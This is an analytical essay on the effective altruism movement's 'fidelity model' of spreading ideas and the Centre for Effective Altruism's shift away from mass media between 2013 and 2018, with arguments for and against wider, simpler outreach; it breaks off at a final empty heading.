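# The fidelity model: effective altruism's argument against spreading ideas through short messages

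## Effective altruism's turn away from mass media, 2013–2018

The fidelity model is an argument about how a movement should spread its ideas. "Fidelity" means how much of an idea's content and nuance survives when one person passes it to another. Kerry Vaughan (2017), who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, set out the model in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* with effective altruism's ideas in mind. He argued that complicated ideas lose their nuance in newspapers, on social media and in other short messages, and that people who want to pass them on intact should prefer conversation, conferences, books and podcasts.

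Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members work on problems such as global poverty, factory farming and threats to humanity's survival. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and supports its local groups. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours developed within CEA. Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives, and 80,000 Hours advises graduates on careers that do good. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, did much of the talking to the press.

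### Earning to give and its headlines

Vaughan's main example of an idea that the press had mangled was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The careful case for it begins with replaceability. If a graduate turns down a charity job, another applicant will usually do it almost as well, so by taking it she adds only the difference between them. But a banker who gives away half his salary probably holds a post that would otherwise have gone to someone who gave away very little. Comparative advantage narrows the advice, because some people do far more good as researchers or managers than as donors. A job can be worth taking for the career capital (skills, contacts and reputation) that it builds for later. Money is also fungible, so a donor can redirect it when a better cause turns up, while a surgeon cannot redirect her training.

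All this needed a long explanation. MacAskill published a 15-page paper on the subject in a philosophy journal, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote a 100-page master's thesis, and 80,000 Hours discussed it at length on its blog. The press covered it under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", which the *Washington Post* ran in 2013, and "Forget your dreams. Earn to Give." According to Vaughan, people then repeated EA back to its promoters as the idea that one should earn as much as possible and give it to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator.

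Vaughan acknowledged that MacAskill and others had also given the press a simplified version on purpose, hoping that the larger audience would make up for the distortion. Someone at 80,000 Hours, probably MacAskill himself, gave a harsher account in a comment under a 2015 post by MacAskill. The comment said that the group's early marketing, under the name High Impact Careers, had been "quite aggressive" and had relied on comparisons between bankers and doctors. The writer called the result a disaster. People thought the group was being deliberately contrarian ("and they were right"), some thought it was promoting finance for its own sake, and many never noticed that the argument depended on giving to unusually effective charities. Years later, 80,000 Hours was still trying to correct the impression that it recommended only earning to give. Another reader asked what metrics showed a disaster,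 a fair question because the post gives no figures on this.

The organisation's actual influence had drifted from its reputation. Of the 32 career changes from 2015 and 2016 that 80,000 Hours (2016) rated most valuable in its annual review for that year, half were moves into EA organisations and five involved earning to give.

### The media experiment

CEA continued to use the press after the Wall Street headlines. In August 2014, the Ice Bucket Challenge was spreading widely on social media, with people tipping iced water over themselves to raise money for research into the disease ALS. MacAskill criticised it in an article for the online magazine *Quartz*. The article drew about thirty times as many views as his median article and nearly 42,000 Facebook likes. In *Assessing EA Outreach's media coverage in 2014*, MacAskill (2015) tried to estimate the value of this attention.

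About 10,000 readers clicked through to GiveWell. At an estimated $2.78 in donations per visitor, that comes to $27,800, which MacAskill cautiously bounded between $5,000 and $50,000. Another 9,000 or so visited Giving What We Can, where three new members said an online article had brought them. If they meant the *Quartz* piece, it had raised roughly $1 million in pledged donations. Nearly all the measurable value therefore depended on three people whose reasons for joining nobody had yet checked. MacAskill estimated that perhaps one article in twenty would do so well, and concluded that the short-run benefits alone could not justify the time spent writing articles. He expected more benefit in the long run from credibility, practice, and contacts that the movement would not otherwise have made.

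He also suspected that the piece's flaws had helped it spread. He had written it in a hurry, it half-made several points, and its tone was at times snarky. He thought that people share badly supported claims out of annoyance, and that vague claims let readers find whatever they like in the text. In March 2015, two years before Vaughan's article, he took this as a reason to write "fewer but more in-depth articles".

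CEA's outreach team nevertheless made mainstream press coverage a core part of its 2015 strategy, though it described the effort as an experiment that might produce little but noise. It hired a public relations firm for the launch of a book by the philosopher Peter Singer and sent advance copies to more than a hundred journalists. MacAskill planned to save up a series of longer articles to release around the August launch of his own introduction to the movement, *Doing Good Better*. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a critical essay on the movement's forum, counts that book's launch among EA's three major publicity campaigns.

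The results were respectable but hard to interpret. In *Fundraising for 2017*, published in December 2016, CEA reported that the book had sold some 15,000 copies in Britain, 4,800 in the United States and 3,100 in Germany over the previous twelve months. Since July 2015, 143 new members of Giving What We Can, or 12% of the total, had first heard of the pledge from the book. But CEA thought that most of the book's expected value lay in the introductions to influential people it had led to. These numbers do not separate the effect of the campaign from that of the book, because a reader whose friend lent her a copy counts the same as one who saw a newspaper review. The publicity also took different forms. The *Media Coverage* page on William MacAskill's website lists magazine reviews alongside long podcast interviews, one of which, with the writer Sam Harris, had more than 400,000 downloads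 by CEA's count.

A CEA employee was blunter in a comment under a post by .impact, an organisation that supported local EA groups. .impact had cited Singer's TED talk and the Sam Harris interview as evidence that media work brought people into the movement. The employee replied that these were the best outcomes, achieved by people who had spent a lot of time building a following, and were not typical of media outreach. The employee said CEA had "consistently failed to see much of a return" from mass-media stories about EA. The campaign for MacAskill's book had produced mixed results and might not have been worth the effort, the employee added, and promoting Giving What We Can through the press did not seem to have gone particularly well either.

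The comment has no name or date. The exchange belongs to the last months of 2016, since .impact was raising money for its 2017 operations and its representative told another commenter that a survey would go out in January. The author had joined CEA before the book campaign and had dealt with outside public relations firms in a previous job. Vaughan would fit, since he came to CEA in 2014 from a large foundation, according to *Kerry Vaughan*, his biography on the movement's website. Colleagues may also fit, and there is no proof of who wrote it.

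### The change of strategy

CEA's strategy changed in stages over about two years. In July 2016 its trustees merged several largely autonomous projects, including Giving What We Can and the outreach team but not 80,000 Hours, under a single management. In a fundraising document, CEA explained that the projects had grown in an uncoordinated way, a reason with no obvious connection to mass media. Still, the merger meant that one set of managers could now decide how most of these projects would present EA to the public. In the same document, CEA warned that a community of this size should expect "dilution", the weakening of an idea until it adds little to what people already believe.

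The next step was to do fewer things. In its *CEA update, February 2017*, CEA announced that it was closing the division that had handled policy work and advice to philanthropists, and that from then on it would concentrate on developing and strengthening the EA community. Vaughan's article followed on 4 May 2017. It describes three changes that CEA had already made:

- CEA had moved away from the mass media, once a key focus of its work, and towards books and podcasts.
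- It was putting more effort into bringing people together in person, through its EA Global conferences, smaller regional conferences and local groups.
- It had become more interested in giving some of its ideas academic credibility, because universities pass on ideas with high fidelity and can open up further opportunities to do so.

By December the new emphasis had reached most of CEA's work. In *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans*, it reported that it now gave more in-depth support to the best-established local groups instead of basic support to all of them, and acknowledged that it had put more energy into growth than into existing members. A new team held one-to-one meetings with about a third of the attendees at its London conference. CEA had also begun to stress how serious a lifetime pledge is, and it credited this with slowing the growth of Giving What We Can from 58% to 35%. But Giving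 What We Can gained almost as many members in 2017 (848) as in the same period of 2016 (850). The percentage fell because it started 2017 with 2,430 members, up from 1,460 a year earlier. Recruitment might have risen without the new emphasis, but it isn't possible to tell from CEA's figures.

A year after Vaughan's article, CEA had made the model part of its strategy. *CEA's 2018 strategy*, last updated in May 2018, cites the model by name to support the claim that EA's message often becomes distorted in the mass media, online discussions and conversations about EA. CEA concluded that it might need long-form communication to convey the message properly, and that meeting in person might be uniquely useful. It also listed distorted versions of EA ideas and the dilution of the community among the most important risks it faced.

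### Students by the thousand

The turn was much less complete than this chronology suggests. 80,000 Hours spent 2016 growing as fast as it could. In a progress report covering the year to June, 80,000 Hours (2016) announced that its newsletter was gaining new subscribers at about 16 times the previous year's rate. That autumn it signed up 10,000 students at 12 target universities, and promoting its career guide as a book brought in a further 15,000 subscribers. For 2017 it planned more marketing, aiming to reach most of its target audience at top universities.

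| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (January–November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New newsletter subscribers, 80,000 Hours | 2,283 | 23,271 | 56,173 |
| Unique visitors to its website | 149,164 | 513,697 | 834,310 |

CEA was doing much the same on a smaller scale. Its *CEA update, October 2016* reported 6,863 new newsletter subscribers in one month, some from stalls at student fairs. CEA was also buying Facebook advertisements at about $2 per sign-up, and thought it could spend $140,000 giving away copies of *Doing Good Better* the following winter.

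None of this strictly contradicts the model. A student who leaves an email address at a stall has not yet learned a garbled version of the ideas, and 80,000 Hours could next offer her a career guide of more than 20,000 words and perhaps a workshop. The organisation gave workshops to over 2,000 people in 2016, and by its own count about 10% of them had already significantly changed their plans. So the movement still wanted to reach large numbers of people, but was moving away from doing it through short press stories with no fuller explanation to follow.

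### What the model caused and what it explained

Vaughan's article cannot have started the turn, because the late-2016 comment shows that CEA was already promoting EA through the media only where the audience was "large and promising" and the format, such as a podcast, allowed it to discuss the issues in depth. Arepo also had the sense that CEA had been following the model unofficially well before 2017. Vaughan credited the model only partly for the changes, which he said had come from it "along with other models and observations". The ideas in the article may have circulated in the office before he wrote them up, and MacAskill's remarks about vague writing suggest that some of them did.

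The commenter at CEA gave two reasons for the policy: the poor return, and worry about putting EA in front of a large audience without the chance to explain it properly. These reasons have different implications. If press stories achieve little, an organisation should stop hiring publicists but can still take a call from a friendly journalist. It should think hard before taking that call if press stories do lasting harm.

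At the end of 2016, CEA had much better evidence for the first reason. It had counted visitors, pledges and book sales, but its evidence of lasting harm was the testimony of people who had promoted earning to give and regretted how they had done it. Their testimony deserves some weight because they were describing their own mistake, but nobody had measured the damage. MacAskill guessed that the *Quartz* article did more good than harm, and that one such piece did little damage to EA's reputation. He was more worried about the effect of a series of them.

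CEA's needs had also changed. In November 2015 Todd had argued that the movement was shorter of talented people than of money, largely because a big foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project, had begun to fund its causes. By 2018 CEA no longer treated recruiting new donors as a priority. A newspaper article can plausibly persuade a reader to give to a malaria charity, but it is much less likely to turn her into a researcher. The press would therefore have lost some of its appeal to CEA even if all coverage of earning to give had been accurate.

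The fidelity model could add a reason for caution that did not depend on the campaigns' results. Vaughan's argument implied that even a successful campaign could leave the movement worse off, by making a simplified version of EA famous. Disappointing campaigns alone might only have shown that CEA was bad at publicity and should hire better people.

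## The fidelity model's argument and its assumptions

Vaughan illustrated fidelity with an old film camera that makes his red shirt look blue. Anyone who sees only the film will get the colour wrong, so the camera has low fidelity.

The example is easy to follow because the shirt is red and anyone in the room could check. Arepo objects that EA has no such fixed original. One of the most admired posts on the movement's forum describes EA as a question, not an ideology, and on that view, someone who changes an idea while passing it on may improve it. The objection is stronger for EA as a whole than for a particular argument, because a reader can check, for example, whether a summary of earning to give mentions replaceability.

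### Whispers, notes and forwarded emails

Vaughan introduced the model with the telephone game, in which children pass a whispered message along a line. Each player has to understand, remember and repeat the message, and the errors accumulate. If the players passed written notes instead, the last version would probably be much closer to the first, apart from a few mistakes due to bad handwriting. If they forwarded an email, the last player would get an exact copy. Vaughan concluded that every channel falls on a continuum, from those that keep almost nothing of a message to those that keep almost all of it.

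He then said that EA's problem takes a slightly different form. The audience generally receives the message the speaker sends, but EA is a large set of connected ideas, and a short format forces the speaker to leave out the connections before sending it. For example, someone may read that graduates can do good by working in finance, understand every word, and still get the wrong idea because the message left out replaceability and the choice of charity.

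The article's argument therefore involves two kinds of loss, copying errors and missing context, which need different remedies. Forwarding an email prevents copying errors but doesn't supply missing context, so a thousand people can forward a misleading headline without changing a letter. A long conversation can supply the context, but the listener must rely on her memory when she repeats the idea to a friend and may introduce errors.

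We can't tell from Vaughan's evidence which loss had occurred. Besides the earn-as-much-as-you-can version of EA, he reported hearing that EAs care only about interventions supported by randomised controlled trials, which are experiments that assign a treatment by chance. A person could get that idea from an article that mentioned only such trials, or from forgetting most of an excellent talk. Vaughan thought cleverer wording would help somewhat but was unlikely to solve the problem.

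Social media can also distort an idea by selecting which versions of it people see. According to *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, a post on the movement's forum, feeds reward the most extreme version of an idea, so the version that spreads is a provocative soundbite. Even if careful versions exist and nobody has miscopied them, few people see them. The post is based on its writer's impressions of Twitter and TikTok, though MacAskill had similar suspicions about why his *Quartz* article did so well.

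### Four questions about a channel

Vaughan proposed four components for judging a channel's fidelity. Breadth is the number of ideas a speaker can explore through the channel, and depth is the amount of nuance she can add to them. Environment is whether the audience is in a setting that helps people change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adapt the message over time to improve its fidelity.

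Vaughan's example of an extremely low-fidelity channel was a heated political discussion on Twitter, which fails on all four components. His high-fidelity examples were a long personal conversation and a conference of several days with experts from the EA community. He did not assess newspapers, podcasts or books against the components, but this isn't hard to do.

| Channel | Breadth | Depth | Environment | Feedback |
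|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel on Twitter | Very few ideas | Almost none | Bad, because people are defending a side | Plenty of replies, few of them useful |
| Newspaper feature | A few ideas, which the journalist selects | A paragraph or two on each | Mixed, because many readers are skimming | Little before publication, and corrections reach few readers |
| Podcast interview | Many | High | Good, because listeners chose to spend the time | The host can ask what a listener would ask |
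| Book | Many | Very high | Good, for readers who get past the first chapter | Slow, through reviews and new editions |
| Conference of several days | Many | High | Good, because people meet face to face | Immediate |

A podcast can spend more time correcting misconceptions about a movement than most newspaper features have room for. In the 80,000 Hours episode *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) spent about ten minutes on the misconception that EA is only about donating money to fight poverty, and another five on the misconception that it includes a moral obligation to give. They reached Todd's definition of EA after 21 minutes.

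The components are less useful for choosing between good channels. A book allows more depth than a conference but less feedback, and the model doesn't rank them because Vaughan gave the components no weights. It is also unclear whether strength on one component can make up for failure on another. A three-hour argument with a hostile relative offers breadth, depth and constant feedback, but it may not change anyone's mind. *Models of Community Building*, a later summary of the Centre for Effective Altruism's thinking, gives only a looser rule: a method is likely to have higher fidelity if it allows more ideas or more nuance, in an environment where feedback is possible.

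The four components also leave out reach. This is reasonable in a definition of fidelity, because a small audience doesn't make a message less accurate. But an organisation deciding where to spend its money also needs to know how many people each channel will reach.

Conferences and newspapers also have different audiences. People who give up a weekend to discuss EA were probably interested and fairly well informed before they arrived. If they leave with an accurate understanding, the format is only part of the reason.

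Finally, the components describe what a channel can convey, but speakers still choose what to say, and hostile speakers can use a rich channel too. For example, the podcast episode *Benevolent Billionaire Despotism and US Media’s Softball Treatment of ‘Effective Altruism’* starts from the "Join Wall Street" headline and treats it as an example of journalists praising EA too much.

Friendly speakers can also choose to leave things out, as Gleiberman (2023) thinks EA's leaders did. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, she argued that the movement had two versions from the beginning. The public version focused on donations to the world's poorest people, while the most committed members prioritized the dangers of advanced AI and other threats to humanity's future. She saw this as a deliberate strategy to keep the movement's public image uncontroversial and introduce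 recruits to the stranger ideas gradually. She counted MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* among the public-facing materials, although a book does well on nearly all of Vaughan's components.

The 4,836 published texts Gleiberman studied, including forum posts and strategy documents, are good evidence that introductions to EA dwelt on poverty while insiders were discussing AI. They are weaker evidence of a motive, since a teacher who honestly wanted to explain EA might also begin with the easiest case. Whatever the motive, Vaughan's argument has a problem. If EA's own introductions gave people the impression that it is only about poverty, moving the same introductions from newspapers to books will not correct it.

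### Speech and print

The telephone game is a poor analogy for supporting CEA's strategy. It is played by speaking face to face, and it preserves messages far less well than forwarding text does. Yet CEA was putting its effort into conferences and local groups, and Vaughan thought that meeting in person could be especially high in fidelity.

Part of the explanation is that the game is designed to distort speech, since the players whisper and hear the message only once. In an ordinary conversation, a listener can ask whether EA really wants everyone to become a banker, and the speaker can correct her. Vaughan himself said that people talking in person can concentrate on where they misunderstand each other or disagree. Conversation is therefore well suited to supplying missing context, and he regarded the lack of context as EA's main problem.

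The difficulty comes back when the listener talks to someone else, because she has nothing to forward and must reconstruct the argument from memory. A channel that is best for the first listener can therefore be a poor one for the third. As an invented example, suppose a conversation conveys 90% of an argument, a newspaper feature conveys 30%, and anyone who repeats the argument from memory passes on half of what she knows. After two retellings, only 22.5% of the argument is left from the conversation, while people who forward the article still pass on 30%. The result depends on the numbers chosen. If each retelling kept 60%, the conversation would stay slightly ahead, at 32.4%.

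Books and podcasts avoid this problem, since they have room for context and anyone can pass on an exact copy. For ideas that must spread beyond their first audience, Vaughan's reasoning seems to favour them over conferences, unless attendees bring their friends to the next one.

### Why a movement should mind

Vaughan used two other models to argue that distorting EA's ideas does harm. The claim needed support because some misunderstandings may be harmless. A reader with a crude idea of EA may still give to a malaria charity, and her confusion doesn't hurt the children who receive the bed nets.

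The first came from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, who described people's relation to a movement by their awareness (how much they know about it) and their inclination (how favourably they feel towards it, or would feel if they knew more). Vaughan concluded that raising awareness without raising inclination can bring in supporters quickly while reducing the number who might ever join. His one-sentence version leaves out the important step that people who know about a movement and dislike it tend to make others less favourable too. Publicity does long-term damage if it creates enough opponents, but the case against it is much weaker if it only leaves readers indifferent.

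The model doesn't always favour inclination, either. Cotton-Barratt thought that awareness matters more under any of four conditions:

- The movement has a natural maximum size that nobody can change.
- Nearly everyone who learns enough about it will join.
- Work done early is much more valuable than work done later.
- Inclination is very hard to change compared with awareness.

The last condition may well hold for EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism later judged that inclination seems harder to affect, and chose to focus on informing people who were already inclined toward EA. This is also a reason to prefer conferences to newspapers, but it concerns the choice of audience and would apply even if newspapers reported EA perfectly.

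Cotton-Barratt's example of publicity was a stunt that the press reports widely. His example of "advocacy", which reaches fewer people and aims to make them more favourable, was a persuasive opinion piece in a newspaper. He therefore did not treat newspapers as a bad channel for improving inclination, and Vaughan had to add his own claim that low-fidelity channels are more likely to raise awareness alone. Vaughan called this plausible, assuming that many people would respond well to EA's ideas if they understood them.

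The other model was about dilution. In 2017, people in EA called a cause "high impact" when strong arguments or evidence supported it and the problem was large, relatively neglected, and potentially solvable. Vaughan imagined the phrase coming to mean that a cause has some evidence behind it and some plausible things to do about it. Almost any respectable charity would meet that standard, so a person could adopt EA's ideas and change very little.

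Baron (2019), in *Movement collapse scenarios*, listed dilution among four ways EA might collapse. She imagined many newcomers joining without understanding the core concepts, until "effective" meant as little as "healthy" does on a food packet. She thought members could not simply retreat and continue under another name, because outsiders would still interpret them through the popular version of EA.

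But Baron also thought that if EA became mainstream, slightly better decisions across large parts of society might outweigh the damage to the original movement. She found this plausible for global poverty and animal welfare, but very unlikely for reducing threats to humanity's survival, which may depend on the quality of a few people's ideas. If she is right, how much a movement should worry about dilution depends on which causes it prioritizes.

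Vaughan's main example also fits badly with dilution. "Earn as much as you can and give it away" is more demanding than the careful argument for earning to give, and stranger to most people. This distortion made EA more extreme, whereas dilution should bring it closer to what people already believe. Both can happen to the same movement, but an example of this kind of distortion is not evidence of dilution.

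Vaughan's article was more tentative than the strategy CEA later built on it. He said that simplification is fine in some cases, since the earning-to-give stories probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than MacAskill's philosophy paper. He qualified his summary of Cotton-Barratt's model with "given some assumptions". He was unsure whether dilution was a serious worry, and claimed only that low-fidelity messages would make it significantly worse if it was.

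### The argument step by step

Vaughan did not set out his argument as a list of premises. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. EA consists of many connected ideas, and a person who learns a few of them without the rest ends up with something importantly different.
2. Newspapers and social media leave little room for the rest. Long conversations, conferences, books and podcasts leave much more.
3. So people who learn about EA from newspapers and social media tend to get a distorted version.
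4. Distorted versions put off people who would have liked the real ideas, and some of these people put off others, so that fewer people eventually join.
5. Distorted versions also dilute the ideas, until following them makes little difference to what anyone does.
6. The harm from steps 4 and 5 is greater than the benefit of reaching more people.
7. So people who want to build the movement should prefer the richer channels and be cautious about newspapers and social media.

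If distortion puts off enough people, the argument works without the step about dilution, which Vaughan himself doubted. It does need step 6, and he gave no argument for it. He observed that short messages put the ideas at risk in exchange for wider distribution, but he did not try to show that the risk outweighs the benefit. That may be why he recommended only caution. To derive a ban on press interviews from these premises, someone would have to show that the harm is large and that careful interviews don't avoid it.

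### What the argument takes for granted

CEA's strategy also requires rich channels to preserve ideas each time they are passed on, but Vaughan's examples of rich channels all concern a speaker and the people she addresses directly. Baron noticed that this is not enough. She wanted the movement to grow slowly, so that newcomers could absorb its ideas correctly before spreading them. Her remedy assumes that people who have understood an argument will pass it on well, and that they won't pass it on until they have understood it. Neither assumption is obvious, and new converts, who may not yet understand the argument, are often the keenest to talk.

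The argument also assumes that bad first impressions last. Cotton-Barratt's definition of inclination includes how a person would feel if she knew more. A reader who dislikes the headline about Wall Street but would approve of EA once somebody explained it therefore still has a high inclination, and the headline has done no permanent harm. It does harm if she refuses to hear the explanation, or hears it and still sees EA as a club for bankers. This is lock-in, the persistence of an early impression after its source has tried to correct it. Vaughan's only evidence of lock-in was that people repeated the distorted versions. One of the open questions Cotton-Barratt listed was how quickly shifts in attitude decay.

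The model also assumes that depth is worth more than reach. Suppose a conference has 500 guests and a newspaper article has 500,000 readers. If the article does its average reader any good, the average guest must gain more than a thousand times as much for the conference to do more good overall. That is possible, since one guest might change her career, while most readers will soon forget the article. If the article does lasting harm on average, this comparison is unnecessary, because a larger readership only increases the harm. Someone who is confident that bad impressions last therefore has less to prove about the value of depth.

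Arepo argues that CEA never settled whether a few people doing roughly what the movement wants would achieve more than many people doing something a bit like it. Vaughan's article contains only anecdotes on the matter. Cotton-Barratt gave a better reason for preferring depth in a foreword added to his paper in November 2017. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, he wrote, and some people have much more to contribute to a given problem than others, so the ideal community for some problems might be quite small. He added that global poverty benefits from more supporters even when the movement is large, so the strength of this reason also depends on the cause.

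The remaining assumption is that people who aren't reached through a poor channel will be reached through a rich one. Vaughan compared the two kinds of channel with each other, but when an organisation declines an interview, the newspaper's readers may read nothing about EA, or they may read what somebody else has written. In a comment under Arepo's essay, Todd said that, as he understood it, CEA had a policy of minimising its contact with the media from around 2017 to 2019 and became much more open to coverage from 2020.

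*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* is a draft that an adviser on political social media posted on the movement's forum. It accepts the model but rejects this way of applying it. The adviser compares EA's reputation to meeting a stranger who has heard about you from a mutual acquaintance and expects someone slightly different. If EA has no official presence on social media, its reputation there depends entirely on such second-hand accounts, and even well-meaning people will leave out important details. The adviser had six years' experience and had trained more than 500 activists, but offered no measurements from EA itself.

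The adviser's conclusion is compatible with everything Vaughan wrote about fidelity. Even if Twitter is a poor place to explain EA, it can still be right for effective altruists to explain it there if other people are going to describe it there anyway. CEA's later summary is consistent with this, since it recommends moving away from the mass media but also thinking about how to retain nuance on any platform.

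## The case for wider and simpler outreach

Few of the people who wanted EA to reach a wider audience thought short messages could convey its ideas intact. They accepted most of Vaughan's account of how ideas lose nuance, but disagreed about how the movement should respond.

### The gap that silence leaves

The social media adviser's comparison with meeting a friend of a friend applies to praise as well as criticism. If your mutual friend has described you too flatteringly, the stranger will be disappointed when they meet you. If the description is bad enough, the stranger won't try to get to know you at all. You can't control what your friend says, but you can talk to the stranger yourself.

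The adviser wanted a range of accounts with different purposes. One might publish accessible research on giving, ask for donations and stay out of arguments, while individuals answered the critics. EAs tend to answer criticism by citing EA texts, which suits people already in the community, but the critics often write in plain language for everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that EA's social media presence was weak. In *All of curunwe's Comments + Replies*, curunwe described reading about EA online for a day, then looking for Instagram pages to follow. curunwe could not easily find one for EA, 80,000 Hours or Giving What We Can that had been kept up since 2016. *Concerns regarding EA marketing*, a post on the movement's forum, calls EA's social media efforts lacking, and a commenter there believed that CEA had deliberately stayed off social media, partly out of concern for fidelity. Others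 did post about EA on social media. In *Charlie G's quick takes*, Charlie G reported a TikTok video about EA with more than 100,000 likes and, by TikTok's count, almost a million views. The video begins with one of Peter Singer's thought experiments and takes its moral demand seriously, but presents several EA activities in a bad light, including the millions spent on AI safety conferences.

An official account could have replied to that video, but supplying missing context would not have been enough, because someone can know exactly what the conferences are for and still object to the cost. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) makes a similar point about a much larger problem. hbesceli, who used to work at CEA, quotes its recent admission that "we've let critics define us", which is close to the adviser's complaint, but thinks the deeper damage came from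 FTX. EA's leaders had supported and celebrated the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. People lost trust in EA partly for good reason, and better communication can't restore that trust until EA has earned it again.

The best reply to the adviser is that an official account would have the same problem, because its most provocative post would spread furthest, now with EA's name attached. The forum writer who blamed algorithms for spreading soundbites had worked on the growth of technology products, where the golden rule was to remove "cognitive friction" by making users feel something instantly and giving them an easy way to share it. EA depends on that friction, because its arguments require readers to slow down and distrust their first intuitions. The writer also objected to the time involved, having watched researchers spend hours in Twitter threads correcting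 bad-faith readings of their work.

This is a good reason to doubt that a careful video could catch up with a viral one. It is a much weaker objection in curunwe's case, because someone who goes looking for EA will find an official page whatever the feed promotes. The two writers also disagree less than they seem to. The critic of algorithms thought deleting all the accounts was unrealistic, and asked whether EA needed specialist communicators to translate research for the public, which is roughly what the adviser was offering.

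A short message can also avoid the problem by explaining very little. Another forum commenter suggested using influencers to send people to the 80,000 Hours career guide. The influencer would only have to make the audience curious, because the guide explains the ideas. Some people will form an opinion of EA without clicking, so even a message that only promotes the guide needs to be accurate.

### Effective giving as a safer idea

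Effective giving means donating money where it will do the most good, without necessarily changing one's career or joining a movement. Ayuda Efectiva, a non-profit that makes such donations easy and tax-deductible in Spain, launched in June 2020. In the forum discussion of the launch, the organisation's representative acknowledged effective altruism's reluctance to use the mass media but wanted coverage anyway. The risk of misrepresentation seemed lower for effective giving than for the movement as a whole, and a new organisation often gains more from slightly inaccurate coverage than from none.

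Vaughan agreed, commenting that his article had not discussed risk assessment and that some misunderstandings do more harm than others. He considered effective giving relatively safe to spread because it is close to ideas society already has, and because several attempts to spread it had not had any particularly bad results. When he asked for counterexamples, another commenter could think of only one, which had come from a personal exchange, not from the media, and had probably affected a single person's donations.

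This brief concession matters because Vaughan's four components only help to estimate how badly a channel will distort an idea. To decide whether to use the channel, an organisation also has to estimate how much harm the distorted version would do. A reader who half understands an article about malaria nets may give to a slightly worse charity, whereas a student who half understands earning to give may spend years in a job that is wrong for her and does little for the people she hoped to help. It could therefore be sensible to promote malaria nets in a newspaper where promoting earning to give would be reckless.

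Supporters of the fidelity model can still question how far the exception extends, because earning to give is also an idea about donations, and it is the one that went wrong. So a message about where to donate is safe, but adding advice on how to live makes it riskier. CEA's chief executive made a similar distinction in 2022. He thought a community of donors who followed the recommendations of GiveWell and similar organisations could grow by more than 200% a year, because its members wouldn't all need to understand the reasoning deeply. He did not think such fast growth would work in fields such as AI safety, where researchers are still arguing about the basic questions.

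Vaughan's first reason also has a drawback. People can easily accept an idea that resembles what they already believe, but they can do so without changing anything. For example, "give effectively" could come to mean "give to a reputable charity", a dilution that counting scandals would not detect.

Ayuda Efectiva simplified its message by introducing ideas in stages, a strategy that someone from the organisation later described as a wedge. It first invited Spaniards to consider giving at all, and then introduced effectiveness and equal concern for people in other countries, which were already "two huge asks". It left animals out as too much for that stage, and only gradually brought in causes beyond global health and poverty. A donor who stops at the early stages learns a version of EA that is mostly about poverty, which is the public version that Gleiberman criticised. However, Ayuda Efectiva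 listed animal welfare and the promotion of EA among its purposes from the beginning, so donors could find out about its wider aims.

### A basic version for everyone

In *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, published two months after Vaughan's article, Kaj Sotala (2017) asked readers to imagine a theocratic world where hardly anyone cares about science. A thinker who wants more science could either gather a few exceptional people into an academy or spread attitudes that bring her society to a modern view of science about a hundred years early. Sotala thought the second plan would plainly achieve more, because a society that values science will found many academies.

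He proposed that EA should do the same by openly distinguishing two levels:

- High-level EA compares all causes and looks for whatever does the most good in the world.
- Low-level EA takes a cause for granted and uses EA's concepts to pursue it more effectively.

Sotala's example of the low level was a person committed to providing guide dogs for blind people. EAs usually regard this as a poor use of money compared with cheap ways of preventing blindness or saving lives. He would not try to talk her out of it, but would encourage her to ask whether something could help blind people more than guide dogs do, to collect data on breeds and training methods, and to consider whether she would do more good as a trainer, an administrator or a donor.

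He expected this to improve charities everywhere. He also expected that a public that took EA's concepts for granted would produce more people willing to apply them to the choice of cause. He cited environmentalism as a precedent, since its ideas had become so widely accepted that Charity Navigator, an American charity evaluator, listed more than 400 environmental charities. He also thought that people absorb an idea by using it, so the staff of a guide-dog charity who work through these questions may learn EA's habits of thought better than someone who has only read about them.

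The philosopher Amy Berg describes a comparable case in *Effective Altruism*, a preprint about how wide the movement should be. Anne cares about reproductive rights because of her own life, and she researches which charities best secure them for very poor women in the developing world. Berg considers her clearly compatible with "big-tent" EA, even though Anne hasn't concluded that this is the best way to do good overall.

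Sotala was recommending something close to the dilution Vaughan feared. The guide-dog charity would at least change how it works, but it would still not adopt the idea that many EAs consider their most valuable.

One commenter objected that low-level EA is roughly EA without the choice between causes, which is often where the biggest gains seem to lie. Suppose that a guide-dog charity does one unit of good per dollar, that EA's concepts double this, and that the best cause does 100 units per dollar. A donor who switches to the best cause then adds 99 units per dollar, while one who stays with guide dogs adds one. If everyone gives the same amount, it takes 99 improved guide-dog donors to match one who switches. These numbers are invented, but if causes do differ this much, the basic version needs a very large audience to be worthwhile.

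Sotala answered that the basic version would also attract more people to the advanced one. A smaller percentage of newcomers would reach it, but there would be many more newcomers. He admitted that he had no firm support for this and that it would have to be tested. If he is wrong and the basic version satisfies people who would otherwise have gone further, his proposal would reduce the number of converts to the advanced version.

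Carl Shulman worried that a narrow goal can lead people to do harm. He cited media discussions that compared actions only by their carbon emissions, as if a person's existence in a rich country were bad because she causes $2,000 of climate damage, ignoring the rest of her life and work. Sotala conceded that this could happen. He was less troubled by the objection that a two-level movement would mislead people by recruiting them through their favourite cause and later promoting another. He said EAs were already working at both levels, and naming the levels would make it easier to be open about them. This seems right, though the names would help only if recruiters used them with the people they recruit.

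The analogy with science had problems too. A commenter pointed out that the Royal Society, an elite group whose early members included Newton and Boyle, helped to create Britain's scientific culture by doing science. Sotala replied that achievements only spread a norm if people notice them, and most people have never heard of Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whose wheat varieties helped to prevent famine. He accepted without argument that changing a civilisation's mindset takes a long time, so anyone who expects a threat to human survival soon should concentrate on that threat now.

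### A movement a thousand times larger

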